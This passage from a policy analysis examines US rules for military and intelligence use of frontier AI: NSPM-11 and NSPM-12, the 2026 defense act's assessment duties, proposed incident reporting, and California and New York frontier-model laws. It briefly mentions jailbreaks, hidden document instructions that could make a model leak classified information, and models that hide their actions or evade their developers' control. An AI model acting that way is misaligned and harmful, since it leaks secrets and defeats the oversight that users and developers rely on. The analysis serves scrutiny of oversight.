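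The memorandum also does not define a material modification. Retraining a model would surely count, and correcting a spelling mistake in its menu would not. A change to the software that blocks dangerous requests is less clear, because it could alter which answers a soldier receives without changing the model itself. The clause might also affect refusals that the supplier built in before delivery, since a refusal can be said to prevent the model's use. But the government can test for these refusals before accepting a model, and they do not let the supplier intervene later.

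The rule is easy to justify. People could die if a navigation tool stopped working in combat because its supplier disagreed with the war. The rule also protects against an adversary who breaks into the supplier's systems and tampers with an update. Even someone who sided with Anthropic over surveillance could reasonably want the military to have this protection.

### Ending contracts with suppliers

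NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with section 2. The duty also covers companies that provide services as subcontractors, as Anthropic did through its partners' platforms. Agencies may end a contract for default, which means the supplier failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault.

Observers generally see this as a response to Anthropic. Jack Shanahan, the founder of Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that there was "absolutely no question" about it. But the text does not mention usage policies or explicitly require suppliers to permit every lawful use. A supplier that openly offered a limited license might argue that it had not prevented the use of anything. An agency would probably reply that restricting missions by contract is inconsistent with a policy of keeping AI available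 for them.

In principle, the duty could also improve safety. Section 2 requires reliable systems, so an agency could invoke it against a company that repeatedly delivered models with serious faults. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the four pillars into contract requirements. Terms that gave testers access to a model's evaluation results, for example, would be more useful than a general promise of reliability.

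An agency can keep a barred supplier for up to a year if national security makes the relationship necessary. Acceptable reasons include urgent operations, testing, and sharing threat intelligence. The agency must reduce the risks and increase oversight, and its head must personally report each exception to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense linked the exception to the NSA's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos model.

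Experts disagreed about how NSPM-11 would affect Anthropic's lawsuits. Shanahan thought it came too late to influence them but could give the administration a "do-over" if it lost. The two courts have since split, and a new attempt to exclude the company could face some of the same objections. NSPM-11 requires termination only as far as the law permits, and a presidential memorandum cannot authorize an agency to punish a company for its speech.

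### When a supplier finds a fault

NSPM-11 has no procedure for a supplier that discovers a safety fault in a model already in use. Suppose a company learns that its model sometimes drops the word "not" from summaries of very long documents. A report that a building is not a barracks could then reach a planner as a report that it is one. The company could withdraw the faulty version from its commercial customers within hours. On a classified military network, several things would have to happen first:

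1. The company warns the government. NSPM-11 does not require a warning or name anyone to receive it, so this duty has to come from the contract.
2. An official decides whether people should keep using the model in the meantime. A controllable system must allow them to stop, but NSPM-11 does not specify who decides or how quickly.
3. The company prepares a corrected version, and the government approves the change if it is material.
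4. The Pentagon tests the new version and installs it, assuming that it follows the practice Anthropic described in court.

Government approval is defensible here. A correction can introduce new errors, and a crew tracking incoming missiles may be safer with a model whose faults it knows than with no model at all. But an official could set the warning aside while analysts keep relying on bad summaries. The company could not withdraw the model on its own, and it would have trouble finding out whether anyone had acted on the warning.

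The duty to end contracts could also discourage companies from giving warnings. A company that reported many faults might appear to have a pattern of delivering unreliable systems, while a competitor that never looked for faults would have nothing to report. A contract could fix this by naming someone to receive warnings, setting a deadline for a decision, and barring the agency from holding good-faith reports against the supplier.

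The drafters seem to have considered the problem at some point. Section 6 defines "AI incident response" to cover detecting, analyzing and repairing malfunctions as well as attacks, but the term appears nowhere else in the memorandum. The classified annex may use it, or the definition may be left over from a deleted provision.

### Competing interpretations

Assessments of NSPM-11 differ partly because they compare it with different policies. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes it as part of a shift toward a more cautious, "custodial" approach. It contrasts the memorandum's testing and surveillance language with Trump's January 2025 order and July 2025 action plan, which mainly sought to remove barriers to AI development. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) compares the memorandum with NSM-25 and finds a shift in priority from caution to speed.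 Both comparisons are fair, but the second is more relevant to military users, whose rules before June came from the framework.

EPIC argues that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights without telling agencies how to protect them, while most of its provisions work against those rights. It also objects to the memorandum's wording about the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections extend to many noncitizens. The memorandum cannot remove those protections, but an official who drafts a policy from its wording might include safeguards only for citizens.

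The White House bases its case on accountability, arguing in the memorandum that the public trusts the military because an unbroken chain of command connects soldiers to elected leaders. On this view, holding commanders responsible for using AI properly is better than adding committees that delay useful tools while rivals proceed with little regard for oversight. But accountability often comes after the harm, and outsiders need information to judge whether it worked. The Pentagon has not released its findings on Minab, so the public cannot see whether anyone was held accountable for that strike.

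Horowitz, who sees mostly continuity with the Biden policy, supports the principle of human responsibility but doubts the people applying it. Accountability depends on officials who respect institutional checks, and Horowitz argues that this White House has acted throughout its term as though executive power had no limits. This is a political judgment, but it matters for NSPM-11 because the memorandum leaves so much to the officials who implement it.

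Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, is more favorable. Nguyen describes the approach as "assured intelligence," meaning that the government depends on technology it cannot build, so it must develop its own ways to verify it. Nguyen contrasts this with the Biden policy of voluntary testing through NIST. This slightly overstates the difference, because NSM-25 already left agencies to judge whether a model suited their own work. Still, common test methods and a dedicated test range would give agencies tools that NSM-25 did not provide.

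Nguyen also notes that NSPM-11 establishes that the government controls a deployed system, but not who decides which uses are lawful when the law is unclear. Nguyen wants Congress to settle that question and to write the main safeguards into statute, along with funding for independent evaluation. Senator Elizabeth Warren has demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

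### NSPM-12 and its cybersecurity rules

NSPM-12, which Trump signed on June 12, re-established the Committee on National Security Systems. The memorandum's cybersecurity rules also cover systems that run AI models. Nextgov's commentary *NSPM-12* (2026) argues that agencies will find the memorandum unusually hard to evade because it names responsible officials, sets firm deadlines and relies on a governance body that can issue binding directives.

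That body is the committee, which also has to write the AI governance policy. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), its directives can require "any lawful action" to protect a system from a security threat. The committee also takes over the standing orders that the NSA director used to issue, but the director can still issue emergency orders. If the committee issued the AI policy as a directive, agencies would arguably have to obey it under NSPM-12 as well. But NSPM-12 concerns cybersecurity, so an agency might dispute that the committee's power covers a model's accuracy.

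NSPM-12 also avoids the gap that NSPM-11 created. NIST's cybersecurity standards remain the default, so agencies have rules to follow while the committee revises its own. The White House could have handled AI the same way by keeping the 2024 framework, or applying M-25-21, until the new policy was ready.

Agencies must keep an inventory of their national security systems, update it every year and make it available to the NSA. NSPM-12 does not require the inventory to identify which systems use AI. Agencies must also report security incidents above certain thresholds. NSPM-12 gave the NSA director until August 11 to recommend reporting standards and the committee another 60 days to adopt them. Agencies then have 60 days to change their procedures, so the full process could take until around December 9.

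Enforcement is strongest for civilian agencies, because OMB oversees their compliance with help from the NSA. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies answer mainly to their own leaders, who sit on the committee. The NSA can examine a system for vulnerabilities but must first inform the owning agency's chief information officer. NSPM-12 does not authorize anyone to interfere with the methods needed for intelligence collection or covert action.

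For a model already in use, the effect depends on the kind of fault. If a supplier found that hidden text in a document could make its model reveal classified information, the NSA director could order agencies to disconnect the model, provided the threat was substantial. The director probably could not issue that order for the model that drops the word "not", because its incorrect summaries do not threaten information security.

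## Duties that Congress has written into defense and intelligence law

President Trump could cancel Biden's national security framework because it rested only on presidential authority, but no president can repeal a statute alone. Trump signed the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 on December 18, 2025, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025). The act's AI duties will bind the next president unless they expire first or Congress repeals them.

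Statutes also limit officials in the same administration. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could set aside a department testing manual, but not the model assessments that the 2026 act requires. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, contrasts the act's cautious provisions with Hegseth's tolerance for risk, and warns that the Pentagon may still apply the assessments with less attention to safety than the text suggests.

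### The 2026 defense act

Kraus notes that most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has come through the yearly defense authorization acts. The 2026 act has four main sections on the safety and security of the Pentagon's AI, not counting section 1061 on waivers for autonomous weapons.

| Section | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Adopt a cybersecurity policy for AI across the department | June 16, 2026 |
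| 1513 | Update Congress on security requirements for AI suppliers | June 16, 2026 |
| 1533 | Set up a team on model assessment | June 1, 2026 |
| 1533 | Name lead offices for different kinds of AI use | January 1, 2027 |
| 1533 | Finish the assessment framework | June 1, 2027 |
| 1533 | Finish assessing all major AI systems | January 1, 2028 |
| 1535 | Set up a committee on advanced AI | April 1, 2026 |
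| 1535 | Send the committee's report to Congress | January 31, 2027 |

Section 1512 requires a policy on attacks against AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the policy must address counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, unauthorized access and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), among other risks.

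Section 1513 requires a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for AI, which the Pentagon must apply to its contractors by amending its purchasing regulations or taking similar action. Congress told the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks. Based on Hegseth's strategy, Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to favor speed, and they urge Congress to check that the comparison is rigorous. Section 1513 of the House's 2027 draft is an unrelated provision on autonomous weapons and targeting software.

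Both of those sections concern security, while section 1533 deals with how well models work. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) reproduces the text. The chief digital and AI officer leads a team that must write a standard framework for assessing the models the Pentagon already uses and guidelines for evaluating those it may use in future. The team must also set levels of assessment based on the risk of each use and design a process for approving uses.

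The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation of how developers built each model, security requirements, and methods and time periods for validating models. It must also cover compliance with "ethical principles", which the Congressional Research Service takes to be the Pentagon's own AI principles. The Pentagon could rewrite those principles, but it could not lawfully leave ethics out of the framework.

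Another required element would let the Pentagon rely on assessments by other agencies. If the Department of Veterans Affairs had tested a model that reads benefit claims, for example, the Pentagon could use the results instead of repeating the tests. This makes sense for general qualities such as resistance to jailbreaks, but a good score on benefit claims is poor evidence that the model can tell a barracks from a school.

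Section 1533 sets no passing score and does not require the Pentagon to stop using a system that performs badly. M-25-21 does require this of civilian agencies. Section 1533 also guarantees no place on the team for the Pentagon's independent testing office, its lawyers or its privacy officials, although the secretary may add them. Most of the guaranteed members run technology or purchasing offices, and the team's stated purpose includes enabling "rapid development or procurement" as well as evaluation.

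Basumallik and colleagues think there is good reason to leave out fixed thresholds, because Congress finds it hard to update technical standards once they are in a statute. They are more critical of undefined terms, such as "governance structures", and of the schedule. Companies release new frontier models many times a year, so a model the Pentagon adopted in early 2026 could be obsolete before anyone had to assess it.

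Under section 1535, the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair a committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). The act does not define AGI, though an earlier version described it as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. By the end of January 2027, the committee must give Congress a forecast of the technology, an assessment of adversaries' plans, and a strategy with "ethical, policy, and technical guardrails" to keep appropriate decisions under human control and prevent misuse.

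The co-chairs are senior enough to change policy, but the committee has no staff or budget of its own. It only has to meet once every three months, so it may have met three or four times before the report is due. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its members will delegate the work to subordinates, who will write an adequate report but put off the difficult decisions. The committee will continue until December 31, 2027, but the act requires no further report from it.

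Section 1532, the act's firmest rule on AI, bans the Pentagon from buying or using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and certain related or foreign sources, with case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. The ban depends on who made a model rather than how well it performs. An official can tell whether a model comes from DeepSeek much more easily than whether an assessment was thorough enough.

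### Which systems count as "major"

The Pentagon must write a framework for all the models it uses, but section 1533 clearly requires it to assess only "major" AI systems. A system is major if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. It is part of, or materially affects, an information system that the Pentagon rates as high-impact, or whose compromise would have a serious adverse effect on operations, assets or people.
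2. At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
3. It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's other functions, including administration.

"High-impact" here is a cybersecurity rating based on how much damage a breach would cause, not the term as OMB defines it in its AI rules. Most important systems would probably meet this condition, because a "serious adverse effect" also satisfies it and that phrase is broad. Nearly everything the Pentagon does would meet the functions condition. In practice, whether a system is major will usually depend on how many users it has.

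Congress also excluded systems that the department uses only for research, development, testing or evaluation and has not deployed operationally. The table applies the definition to five hypothetical uses of a frontier model.

| Use | Users per year | Major? |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant on a department-wide platform | 200,000 | Yes, if a breach would do serious harm |
| Tool that screens applicants for personnel offices | 600 | Yes, on the same condition |
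| Planning tool built for one targeting cell | 40 | No |
| Cyberattack tool that runs 1,000 AI agents | 15 | No, unless each agent counts as a user |
| Experimental model in a military laboratory | 800 | No |

Section 1533 has no exemption for national security systems, so it improves on OMB's rules by covering classified uses that they leave out. But the number of users is a poor measure of danger. An error by the targeting tool could kill more people than any error by the personnel tool, yet only the personnel tool needs an assessment. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon may restrict its most powerful systems to small groups, and suggest that Congress ask how the Pentagon will assess them.

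The user count also depends on what the Pentagon treats as one system. If the targeting cell reaches its model through Maven, which every regional command uses, Maven as a whole would almost certainly be a major system. But an assessment of Maven might still include little about the cell's particular task. If the Pentagon instead treated each tool inside Maven as a separate system, some could fall below 500 users.

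The act does not define a "user" either. Forty analysts might operate a tool whose summaries reach thousands of officers who never open it. A commander who directs many AI agents is still one person. As agents take over work that large staffs used to do, a more powerful system could have fewer users and no longer meet the definition.

### Rules for the intelligence agencies

Sections 6601 to 6603 of the act apply to intelligence work. Section 6601 directs the NSA to write security guidance to help protect advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. The Congressional Research Service's summary mentions no duty to follow the guidance.

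Section 6602 mainly concerns sharing AI systems among intelligence agencies. The intelligence community's chief information officer and chief AI officer must identify systems that several agencies could reuse, and adopt policies and contract terms that allow that reuse. According to Kraus, the section also requires each agency to track the "efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness, and trustworthiness" of the AI it buys or builds.

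This duty appears to cover the hypothetical intelligence agency's hiring tool, so the agency would have to track whether the tool was effective and fair. That is less than M-25-21 requires of a civilian agency, because the duty gives a rejected applicant no right to appeal.

Section 6603 addresses the use of publicly available models in classified settings, which is how an intelligence agency would normally use a commercial frontier model. The intelligence community must develop policies on testing standards for common uses, covering the same eight qualities that agencies must track. Kraus describes the standards as risk-based, so a model that helps identify a terrorist suspect should face stricter tests than one that formats a report. An unusual use might fall outside the standards, even if it were riskier than the common ones.

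The standards could overlap with the test methods that Trump ordered in June, and the agencies might write a single set for both. A later president could cancel the order, but the duty in section 6603 would remain.

The intelligence community's AI ethics principles, from July 2020, are much weaker. Under them, agencies should respect the law, be transparent and accountable, keep AI objective and equitable, center its development and use on people, make it secure and resilient, and draw on science and technology. A companion framework lists questions for staff to consider when they buy, build or use an AI system. Neither document sets a test that a system must pass. The Director of National Intelligence can bind all the agencies to a requirement by putting it in an intelligence community directive, but a later director can rewrite the directive.

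### What is known about compliance

As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing whether the Pentagon had set up the committee on advanced AI, which was due on April 1, or whether the committee had met. The Pentagon may have met the deadline without saying so, because the act does not require it to announce the committee. In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the department's plans within 60 days. Basumallik and colleagues found the request encouraging, since sustained interest from even a few members of Congress could keep the committee among the department's priorities.

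The assessment team should be easier for Congress to track, because the Pentagon must brief the defense committees within 30 days of completing each of the four steps in section 1533. But if the Pentagon never set up the team, it would owe no briefing about it, and the committees would have to notice the missed deadline and ask. The committees may also have received the security update due on June 16 without publishing it.

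The assessment team may not have enough staff of its own to assess every major system by January 2028. The strongest public evidence is that GAO found a staff shortage in the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, whose head also leads the team. The team can borrow people from other parts of the department and will probably need many of them.

### Proposals on incidents and rapid deployment

Besides the provisions on autonomous weapons, Congress considered several additions in 2026. The House Armed Services Committee's May draft of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposes a Pentagon-wide program for reporting AI incidents. On June 2, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which would place reporting duties on the companies that supply frontier models.

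| | House draft | S. 4656 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems covered | Unintended harm, near misses, operation outside approved limits, seriously degraded performance, exploitable weaknesses | Theft, foreign infiltration, tampering, security flaws, worrying behavior not already disclosed |
| Deadline | "Prompt" | 72 hours for theft, infiltration or tampering; 7 days for security flaws and behavior |
| Response | The most serious cases need a corrective plan, with proof that the fixes are in place before operational use continues | The company reports what it has done and sends updates |
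| Protection for the person or company reporting | No retaliation for a good-faith report | Procedures to protect confidential information |
| Reports to Congress | Yearly from 2027 to 2031 | Within 7 days of each initial report |

Either proposal would help the hypothetical supplier whose model sometimes drops the word "not" from long summaries. The House draft would let the company warn a designated official, who could restrict the model's use, and would bar the Pentagon from punishing the company merely for the warning. That would remove one reason for suppliers to stay silent under Trump's June memorandum. S. 4656 would probably require the company to report the fault within a week, as behavior that poses a significant risk to military operations.

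The reporting duty in S. 4656 applies only to companies whose models the secretary of defense has designated as frontier models, so a secretary who designated none would receive no mandatory reports. The House program covers AI of any kind, but its term "prompt" could mean a day or a month.

S. 4656 would also regulate the Pentagon's own use of AI. It would classify certain uses as "high-consequence", including software that recommends targets for lethal attacks. Before the department used such software in operations, an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that it had tested the software realistically, completed a legal review, trained users, and set up monitoring and record-keeping. These requirements would cover the hypothetical targeting cell no matter how few people used its tool.

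The bill would require the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees 15 days before deployment, or within 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances. The requirement covers only the first deployment of a "category" of AI, so after reporting one tool that recommends targets, the Pentagon might not have to report the next. The bill would also restrict AI analysis of people in the United States, an issue at the center of the dispute with Anthropic.

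The House draft's proposal on rapid deployment, by contrast, would write Hegseth's 30-day target into law as the objective of a new framework for putting AI on platforms that serve several parts of the department. The framework would include adversarial testing, supply-chain checks, and a registry of each model's versions and performance. The Pentagon would also have to follow existing test and evaluation rules, so a program manager could not use the target as a legal justification for skipping a required test.

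The proposal expressly requires statistics only on how long it takes to evaluate, authorize, deploy and update AI. Officials who report every year on speed but not on errors have a reason to shorten optional tests. The proposal also lists three earlier sets of requirements that the framework must work with, but it omits the assessments in section 1533. A model could therefore reach thousands of users in a month and wait much longer for its assessment.

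The Senate committee's version of the defense act is also meant to speed up the use of AI, especially AI agents. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, it would set up a department-wide system for using agents "at scale and speed", along with security standards for them. It would also require a study of whether relying on AI is eroding essential military skills. The study matters for human oversight because an officer who no longer plans strikes unaided will find it harder to spot a bad AI recommendation. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, counts more than a dozen AI provisions in the Senate version and describes the Senate as at times more rigid than the House.

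None of these proposals had become law by early December. The Senate referred S. 4656 to its Armed Services Committee, with no public sign that it has advanced as a separate bill. The defense act stalled over other matters. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July because of the Iran war. House Republicans also arranged to attach their version to a disputed bill on voter identification. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's draft.

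### Who checks

The armed services and intelligence committees of Congress have the most power over these agencies, because they can hold hearings, see classified material and restrict money. Section 1509 of the 2026 act, for example, limits funds for a program that connects the military's command networks until the Pentagon delivers a framework for guiding investments and measuring progress. Section 1533 has no such condition, so a late assessment would not automatically restrict the department's funds.

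Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to brief the committees on its "status" in carrying out the section, but not to give them the results of any assessment. Members could learn that the Pentagon had assessed every major system without learning how many had done badly. They can ask for the results, but a committee whose majority supports the administration may not press for them.

Inspectors general work inside the departments, so they can question staff and examine classified records without waiting for a hearing. But the secretary of defense can stop an audit that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence if the secretary considers this necessary for national security, and must explain the decision to Congress. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others, which may make their successors more cautious.

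The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so no president can simply dismiss its staff for an unwelcome report. Its review of the Pentagon's AI office produced some of the few public figures on whether the department can oversee its own AI. GAO has less power to review intelligence activities because it cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Its reports also take months or years, and by then the Pentagon may have replaced the model under review.

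The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has a narrower mandate, centered on efforts to prevent terrorism. It could examine an AI tool that puts travelers on a watchlist, but would have little basis for reviewing one that picks military targets in a conventional war. In January 2025, President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum.

Section 1507 also bars the Pentagon from eliminating certain teams that probe its systems for weaknesses as part of operational testing unless it gives Congress a certification. This provision covers cybersecurity testing and would not necessarily protect the people who check whether a model's answers are right, such as those in the independent testing office, whose funding the Pentagon wants to cut.

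### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, the law professor who faulted Biden's memorandum for requiring no reports to Congress, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes this oversight harder. The first black box is secrecy, which already keeps the public, and often Congress and the courts, from seeing what national security agencies do. The second, inside the first, is the agencies' use of AI models whose reasoning even their developers cannot fully explain.

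Before AI, an overseer with a security clearance could read the classified material and question the officials responsible. If a senator asked why the military had treated a building as a factory, an analyst could describe the evidence and defend the judgment. An analyst who relied on a model may know only that the model ranked the building highly. In that case, the senator can read the secret file and still not be able to tell whether the decision was lawful, competent or well reasoned. The agency's own lawyers and commanders face the same difficulty well before anything reaches Congress.

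Deeks has proposed a rule for the riskiest uses of AI modeled on the law on covert action, which requires the president to approve each operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees. Such a rule would make a senior official answerable before any harm occurred. S. 4656 is largely similar, but it gives the decision to senior Pentagon officials.

One reply to Deeks is that overseers can judge a model by its results without understanding its internal workings, much as a regulator can judge a drug from clinical trials without knowing exactly how it works. If Maven wrongly labeled 3 of 1,000 known civilian buildings as military, a senator who knew nothing about neural networks could understand that figure. This reply answers much of the technical half of Deeks's argument, but it makes secrecy matter more, because the results are usually classified. The figure would also be misleading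 if Maven were tested on current data but used with outdated data.

Another reply is that people are opaque too. An experienced analyst may act on a hunch and invent an explanation afterward, while software can keep an exact record of its inputs and outputs. That could make some AI-assisted decisions easier to investigate than purely human ones, provided someone keeps the records and lets investigators see them. Section 1533 requires documentation of how developers built a model but does not mention logs of how the military used it. The House's incident program would provide access to relevant logs, and S. 4656 would require the Pentagon to keep records of high-consequence uses for later review.

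In practice, the covert-action model may not scale. The Pentagon has hundreds of uses of AI, and no president could examine each of them and every later software update. Deeks's proposal covers only the riskiest uses, so it is workable if the list stays short. Agencies would have a reason to argue that their systems do not belong on the list, and overseers would need enough access to challenge those arguments.

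## US rules on the developers of frontier models

Other rules bind the companies that build frontier models rather than the agencies that use them. California and New York have passed such laws, and members of Congress have proposed three similar bills. The Pentagon buys its models from the same few developers as everyone else, so a duty on the developer could protect military users without mentioning them. That depends on whether the duty still applies once the model, or a special version of it, is on a classified network.

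### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, was the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties:

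1. publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk
2. publish a report before making a new frontier model available to third parties
3. send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services
4. report critical safety incidents to the same office

Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue owe the first and third duties. The third concerns risks from a developer's internal use of its models.

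A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

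New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a final version closer to California's law in March 2026. Both laws require large developers to publish frameworks describing their approach to catastrophic risk and safety incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports.

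### Clauses on federal work

The text of the California Legislature's *SB 53* deals with federal work in three places:

- The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risk from "lawful activity of the federal government".
- Developers may redact what they publish to protect national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as that concern allows, and keep the full version for five years.
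- The act gives way where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

The contract clause may be the broadest. If a contract only requires the developer to keep certain details secret, the developer can usually obey both the contract and the act by redacting them. But if the contract forbids revealing that a model exists, it prevails over the act, and the developer cannot publish a report on the model. The Pentagon helps write these contracts, so it can partly decide how much of California's law applies to its suppliers.

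New York's law is also limited to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A version that a company trains in California and installs on a military network in Virginia might fall outside it.

Neither state could regulate military users directly, because the US Constitution bars states from controlling federal operations. A state that requires Anthropic or OpenAI to publish a report therefore cannot require a military targeting cell to read it.

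### A version with fewer refusals

Suppose a large developer has a commercial model that refuses most questions about nerve agents and intrusion software. The company trains a version that answers them, for analysts who track foreign weapons programs, and delivers it to a classified network that the company cannot access.

When Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025, it said that they refused less when working with classified information and had gone through the same safety testing as its other models.

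The table shows which of California's requirements would cover the hypothetical version.

| Document | Does it cover the government version? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes, because the version is still a frontier model | Describes procedures, not this version's results |
| Report on release | Probably, if the version is new or "substantially modified" | Redactions, or a contract that forbids publication |
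| Assessments of risk from internal use | Only while the developer uses the version itself | The military's use |
| Incident reports | Yes, for the listed kinds of incident | Ordinary errors, and anything the developer cannot see |

The second row is open to argument, but the better reading is that this version needs its own assessment, though the public might see very little of it. The developer could argue that it has not substantially modified the model, because this version contains no knowledge that the commercial model lacked and only vetted staff can use it. But if the company's public report relies on refusals to show that the commercial model is acceptably safe, the report's reasoning does not apply to a version without them.

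The exclusion for lawful federal activity would not apply if a spy stole the version and used it to help make a nerve agent, so the developer should still consider that possibility in its risk assessment. California's incident rule is weaker on theft. It covers theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, only if the theft results in death or injury. A developer would not have to report a theft, as such, that had not yet hurt anyone, even though early warning would be most useful then.

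Ordinary military errors fall almost entirely outside these rules. If Claude had recommended the school in Minab as a target, Anthropic would probably have had no catastrophic harm to report to California, even if the strike was unlawful and therefore outside the federal exclusion. The strike killed far more than the threshold of 50 people, but the missiles were conventional weapons, people reportedly approved the target, and nothing suggests that a model evaded anyone's control.

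### What developers' own documents cover

Developers' safety policies can permit versions of models with fewer safeguards. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov, its responsible scaling policy allowed it to share such a version of a high-risk model with trusted users if other controls gave equivalent assurance. The policy suggested vetting users, restricting access, monitoring use and keeping logs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also treats limiting access to trusted users as a possible safeguard.

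This is a reasonable way to handle a model that could help a terrorist, since a cleared analyst is much less likely to misuse it. But the developer cannot monitor a classified network, so it must trust the Pentagon's controls or negotiate for evidence that they work.

Public documents about a commercial model can also be a poor guide to its government version. In January 2026, Anthropic published a "constitution" describing the values and behavior it wants Claude to have. Anthropic noted that the document covers its general-access models and that some models for specialized uses do not fully fit it. A system card that covers only the commercial release has a similar limitation. If the developer has retrained the government version to refuse less, the card's scores on language or mathematics may still be roughly right for that version, but its refusal rates for dangerous requests will not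 be accurate, and its findings on honesty or obedience might not be.

A procurement officer could ask the developer for a separate card on the government version, though OMB's M-26-04 does not require this for national security systems.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

On June 2, 2026, three days before NSPM-11, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the federal government early access to some frontier models for testing before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies to prepare for classified benchmarking and an access period of up to 30 days. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) reports that the NSA runs the benchmarks and describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment.

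The early-access window applies to "covered frontier models", which reach a certain threshold of advanced cyber capability. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier, and that the signed order expressly prohibits interpreting it as a licensing or clearance requirement. A developer can therefore refuse access without violating the order.

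Refusing may have become harder since. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trump's AI task force has set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, and that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If so, a voluntary program has started to work like a licensing system, but no statute sets out the criteria or lets a company appeal.

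The order's timetable could help the Pentagon meet Hegseth's 30-day target for new models without rushing its tests. If the developer agreed, the department could begin testing during the 30 days before release, giving it up to 60 days. But the NSA's benchmarks measure what a model could do to computer networks, and the department would still need its own tests even if a model had a good result on them.

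### Danger to the public and fitness for a task

Tests of danger to the public measure what a malicious or careless person could do with a model, or what the model might do on its own, while tests of fitness measure whether a particular agency can rely on it for a particular job. The developer or a central laboratory can run most danger tests once for each version of the model. Fitness tests have to use the agency's own data, staff and procedures, and must be repeated when any of these changes.

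For example, suppose a developer tests its model with 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model refuses 990. That result is useful to know before millions of people get access, but it doesn't measure how often the model makes mistakes when summarizing intelligence reports. If the model gets one report in 200 wrong and an agency gives it 10,000 a day, analysts will receive about 50 faulty summaries daily. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the summaries are for and how many of the errors the analysts catch.

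The same result can be bad on a test of public safety and good on a test of usefulness to a security agency. A model that readily finds weaknesses in software is dangerous if criminals can use it, but the NSA may want it for that ability. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents is safer to offer to the public but less useful to an analyst trying to work out whether a factory makes them.

Some faults matter to both developers and military testers. A model that hides what it is doing from its developer might do the same to a military user, so a test that exposes this before release protects all its users. A model that anyone can take over with instructions hidden in a document is a danger to both a bank and a military headquarters. Developer rules help the military most with faults like these, because an agency's small testing team could easily miss them and usually could not repair them.

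### Three federal proposals

By early December 2026, three main proposals on frontier developers were before Congress, none of which had become law. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

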